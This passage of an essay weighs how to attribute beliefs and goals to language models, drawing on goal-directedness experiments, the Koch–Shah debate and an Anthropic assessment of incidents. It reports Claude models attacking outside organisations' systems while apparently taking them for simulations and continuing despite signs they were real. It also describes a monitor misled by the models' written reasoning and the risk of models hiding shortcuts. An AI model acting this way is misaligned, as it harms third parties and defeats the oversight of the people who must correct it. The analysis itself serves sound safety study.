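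The researchers estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict. For the best models, the predictions stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the formula to two ways of posing the decision and tested it on the third, and when they tested it in an area it had not been fitted to. Giving each case two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

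Dennett required new predictions like these, and treating the lectern as an agent produced none. But the experiment tests only belief, because the instructions gave the model its goal. It also covers only questions with two possible answers. A hospital's risk calculator, connected to a simple rule for each kind of decision, would do perfectly on the same test, since one number would predict everything it did. Someone who thinks belief requires richer processing than the calculator's can therefore accept every result and still deny that the model has beliefs. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief consists in being predictable in this way.

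### Do models try as hard as they can?

Goals need a different kind of test. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, measures how fully a model uses its abilities:

score = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the blocks it is given. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high. Each measurement is typically off by about a tenth of the height, but the model can measure any number of times. With four blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Suppose a model is good enough at measuring to average 16.8 cm but actually averages 16.2 cm. It has gained 1.2 cm over random choice, out of a possible 1.8 cm, so its score is 0.67.

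The experimenters tested how well a model could measure by giving it a separate task, estimating the height of one block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that carefully. In another task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third task also required it to build those towers while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupted it. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

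Eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attempted each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Most did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but didn't. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

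The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. The score therefore seems to measure something fairly stable, at least in a world of blocks and for these models, which far more capable ones have since replaced.

We can't tell from a low score what the model was doing instead. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once may be making a half-hearted attempt at the tallest tower, or it may be fully committed to building a decent tower quickly. An experimenter could test which description is right by adding a command that takes ten measurements in one step. A model trying to save time would use the command and build better towers.

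Persistence is also an uncertain sign of agency, because a system that never gives up a goal may be strongly committed to it or may be bad at noticing something better. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes a task in which people and models could drop their current goal for a better offer. On the study's measure of reluctance to switch, people averaged 3.17, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.49 and GPT-5 4.55. Yet GPT-5 completed slightly fewer goals than people, 36.7 against 38.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each.

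Counting how often a model mentions its goal is not enough either. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) looked at 946 plans that models wrote while playing the board game Risk. Gemini mentioned the final objective in 58.5% of its plans, Claude in 3.1% and GPT-5.1 in 0.4%. Players gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when their plans mentioned the objective, and 4.1 on other turns. But most of those mentions must have come from Gemini, which mentioned the objective more often as it got closer to winning. The comparison is therefore partly between Gemini and the other models, and between strong and weak positions.

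An observer also needs to know whether what she learns from one task carries over to others. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) analysed about 9,000 attempts at programming tasks by six systems. They trained a program to predict success from features of the behaviour, then compared which features mattered in each attempt. Some systems behaved much the same whenever they repeated a task but had no stable strategy across tasks. Someone who had watched such a system on one task might predict its behaviour very well on that task but badly on others.

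### A wrong move or a wrong map?

A model may also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings, which the block tests can't detect. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* addresses this by examining the model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. The researchers showed GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, whole grids as text and had it move to a goal square in each. On 7-by-7 grids, 97% of its moves lay on a shortest path, compared with 79% on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidents of layout.

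However, keys distracted the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from texts about games that keys are worth having. An observer who attributed to the model only the goal in its instructions would have predicted these moves incorrectly.

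The researchers then trained a second program to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The reconstructions had about 70% of squares correct, but they usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The paper concludes that many failures come from an inaccurate internal picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

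That figure needs some caution because two of the four moves on an open grid usually lead towards the goal, so even a badly wrong map would make many wrong moves look right. In mazes, where there is less choice, the figure was 37%. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the map. When the experimenters edited the activations to shift the model or the goal, the model's choices changed only if they edited every layer at once. They consider the causal link between the maps and the moves not yet established.

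### Koch and Shah on new situations

Most people who worry about the goals of AI systems worry about what the systems might do in untested situations. In 2021 the researcher Jack Koch argued that we should stop asking whether an AI system "is" an agent and ask how well the intentional stance predicts it. For Koch, whether a system is an agent is not a fact independent of an observer, but how well the stance predicts the system is an objective fact, given what the observer knows.

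Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, accepted this as an account of what people mean by "agent" but denied that it could support arguments about AI risk. According to those arguments, a system will do something new and disastrous once it is deployed. If calling the system an agent means only that the intentional stance has predicted its behaviour well so far, we still need a reason to trust the stance when it predicts disaster. Shah suggested that this reason would have to come from elsewhere, such as how the system works, trends across systems, or the kinds of solution that training tends to favour.

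Koch answered that we can require an intentional description to predict a system's behaviour in new conditions, as well as fit what we have already seen. We would need assumptions about what produces the behaviour to find such a description. Koch saw these assumptions as additions to the intentional stance, which would still tell us what an agent is. By the end of the exchange, the two differed little in their views.

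We can test both positions with an example. A company has an AI system that books hotels. The limit is £150 a night, and the payment software blocks anything dearer. After 1,000 bookings, two descriptions fit everything the system has done:

- It wants the best hotel that respects the company's limit.
- It wants the best hotel it can get, and believes that a payment above £150 will fail.

Both descriptions predicted each of the 1,000 bookings equally well, so by Bayes' rule, an observer who began by thinking the first nine times as likely as the second should still think so. Later, the system receives a notice that the block is off. The first description predicts that it will book a room for £150, and the second that it may book one for £400.

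Both descriptions give the same answer to Koch's question, since each attributes beliefs and a goal to the system and predicts its behavior very well. The observer can call the system an agent without knowing what it will do next. Shah raises a further doubt, that the system may have picked up a habit in training that happens to match both descriptions, and both may fail on the day of the notice.

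Koch's stricter requirement excludes at least one of the two descriptions, but the observer can't apply it until she has evidence about the new case. She might switch the block off in a trial, find out what the developers rewarded in training, or look for the £150 limit inside the network. This doesn't refute Koch's account of the concept, but Shah is right that the concept doesn't help predict what the system will do. Someone who warns that a system will seek power because it is an agent has to explain why the goal she attributes to it will still describe its behaviour in conditions where nobody has observed it.

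### What did Claude believe?

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, interprets real behaviour of this kind. During security exercises, four Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organisations. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In July, Anthropic had reported that the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

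Anthropic attributes the goal of solving the exercise to all four models. It found no sign that the models had other goals or tried to hide what they had done. The beliefs it considers differ from model to model.

| Model | Attributed belief | Evidence for it | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Everything around it is simulated | It repeatedly wrote this in its reasoning | Signs that the systems were real hardly changed its actions |
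| Internal research model | It is in a replica of the internet | It ran tests and drew this conclusion, and it always backed off when researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | It read the test results in a biased way |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target is real, and it has permission to attack it | It answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission 75% of the time | When asked who had given permission, it always conceded that it had none |
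| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The outside systems belong to the exercise | 87% of its passages of reasoning described them that way | Anthropic has examined this case only briefly |

The evidence about Opus 4.7 is the easiest to interpret. Researchers replayed parts of the incident with small changes. When they added a record showing that the target was a long-established business, the model acted against it in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record. When they added a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and most of what the model still did was only reading. The attributed belief that the target was real therefore made little difference to the model's behavior, while the attributed belief about permission changed it, much as turning the dial changes what a thermostat does.

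The same method gave a more troubling result with Mythos 5. At the point where the model committed to a harmful plan, extra signs that the systems were real made it much more likely to write that they might be real (about 88% of replays, up from 11%), but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from following its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

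Its stated belief also depended on the context. When researchers showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself, the instances judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence that way in only 1% of its actions. The network's weights were the same in both cases. Anyone who asks what "Mythos 5" believed therefore has to specify whether they mean the network, which can recognise the evidence, or the instance that had spent hours on the task.

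### Three descriptions of the same behaviour

In July, Mythos 5 was described as wanting to solve the exercise and sincerely believing that nobody could get hurt. Anthropic now thinks the model was biased in reading the evidence and reckless about the consequences. A reckless agent might half suspect that the systems are real and continue anyway.

A third description is that Mythos 5 tends to continue whatever it has recently been doing unless the latest message forbids it. This description involves no belief about reality. Anthropic reports a "momentum effect" that fits it. When researchers inserted a reminder to stay within the task just before the model's next step, the model stopped in 90% of replays, compared with 40% when they inserted the reminder three turns earlier.

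Momentum in the text can't be the whole explanation, because different models responded differently to the same text. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to eight other models, and most of them declined to take the next step at the decisive point more than half the time, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. But this doesn't show that Mythos 5 had a special belief or desire, since one network may just have a stronger tendency to continue than another.

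Anthropic's attempts to reproduce the behaviour in simulated exercises run into Shah's problem. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 in 31%. Whenever Opus 5 did so, its output had correctly described its surroundings as simulated. A model that avoids harming real people and one that doesn't care about them may act differently only outside a simulation. Much of the models' training also takes place in simulations, so good behaviour there may not distinguish the two either.

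A model's written reasoning can't by itself establish what the model believes or wants. Anthropic found that an automated monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning mentioned a simulation and the monitor therefore classed the actions as harmless. Written reasoning can also be incomplete. If developers penalise a model in training for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, it may learn to take them without mentioning them.

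Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's activations with a tool that describes them in ordinary words. In 19% of the actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tool's description indicated that the surroundings were real. The company treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce false descriptions. A description like "this is real" might also reflect only that the web page looked real, not that the model took it to be real.

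To decide between the three descriptions, researchers would have to change the model's activations as well as read them. They would first need to find, in other conversations, a pattern that reliably tracks whether the model treats its surroundings as real. They could then strengthen that pattern at the decisive point in the incident without changing the text. If the attack stopped, the belief in a simulation was helping to produce it, and July's description was at least partly right. If the pattern was already strong and the attack went on regardless, recklessness would be the better description. If the pattern made no difference at any strength, but weakening whatever carries the model's recent course of action stopped the attack, the momentum description would be the best of the three, and the observer would have little reason to mention a belief about reality.
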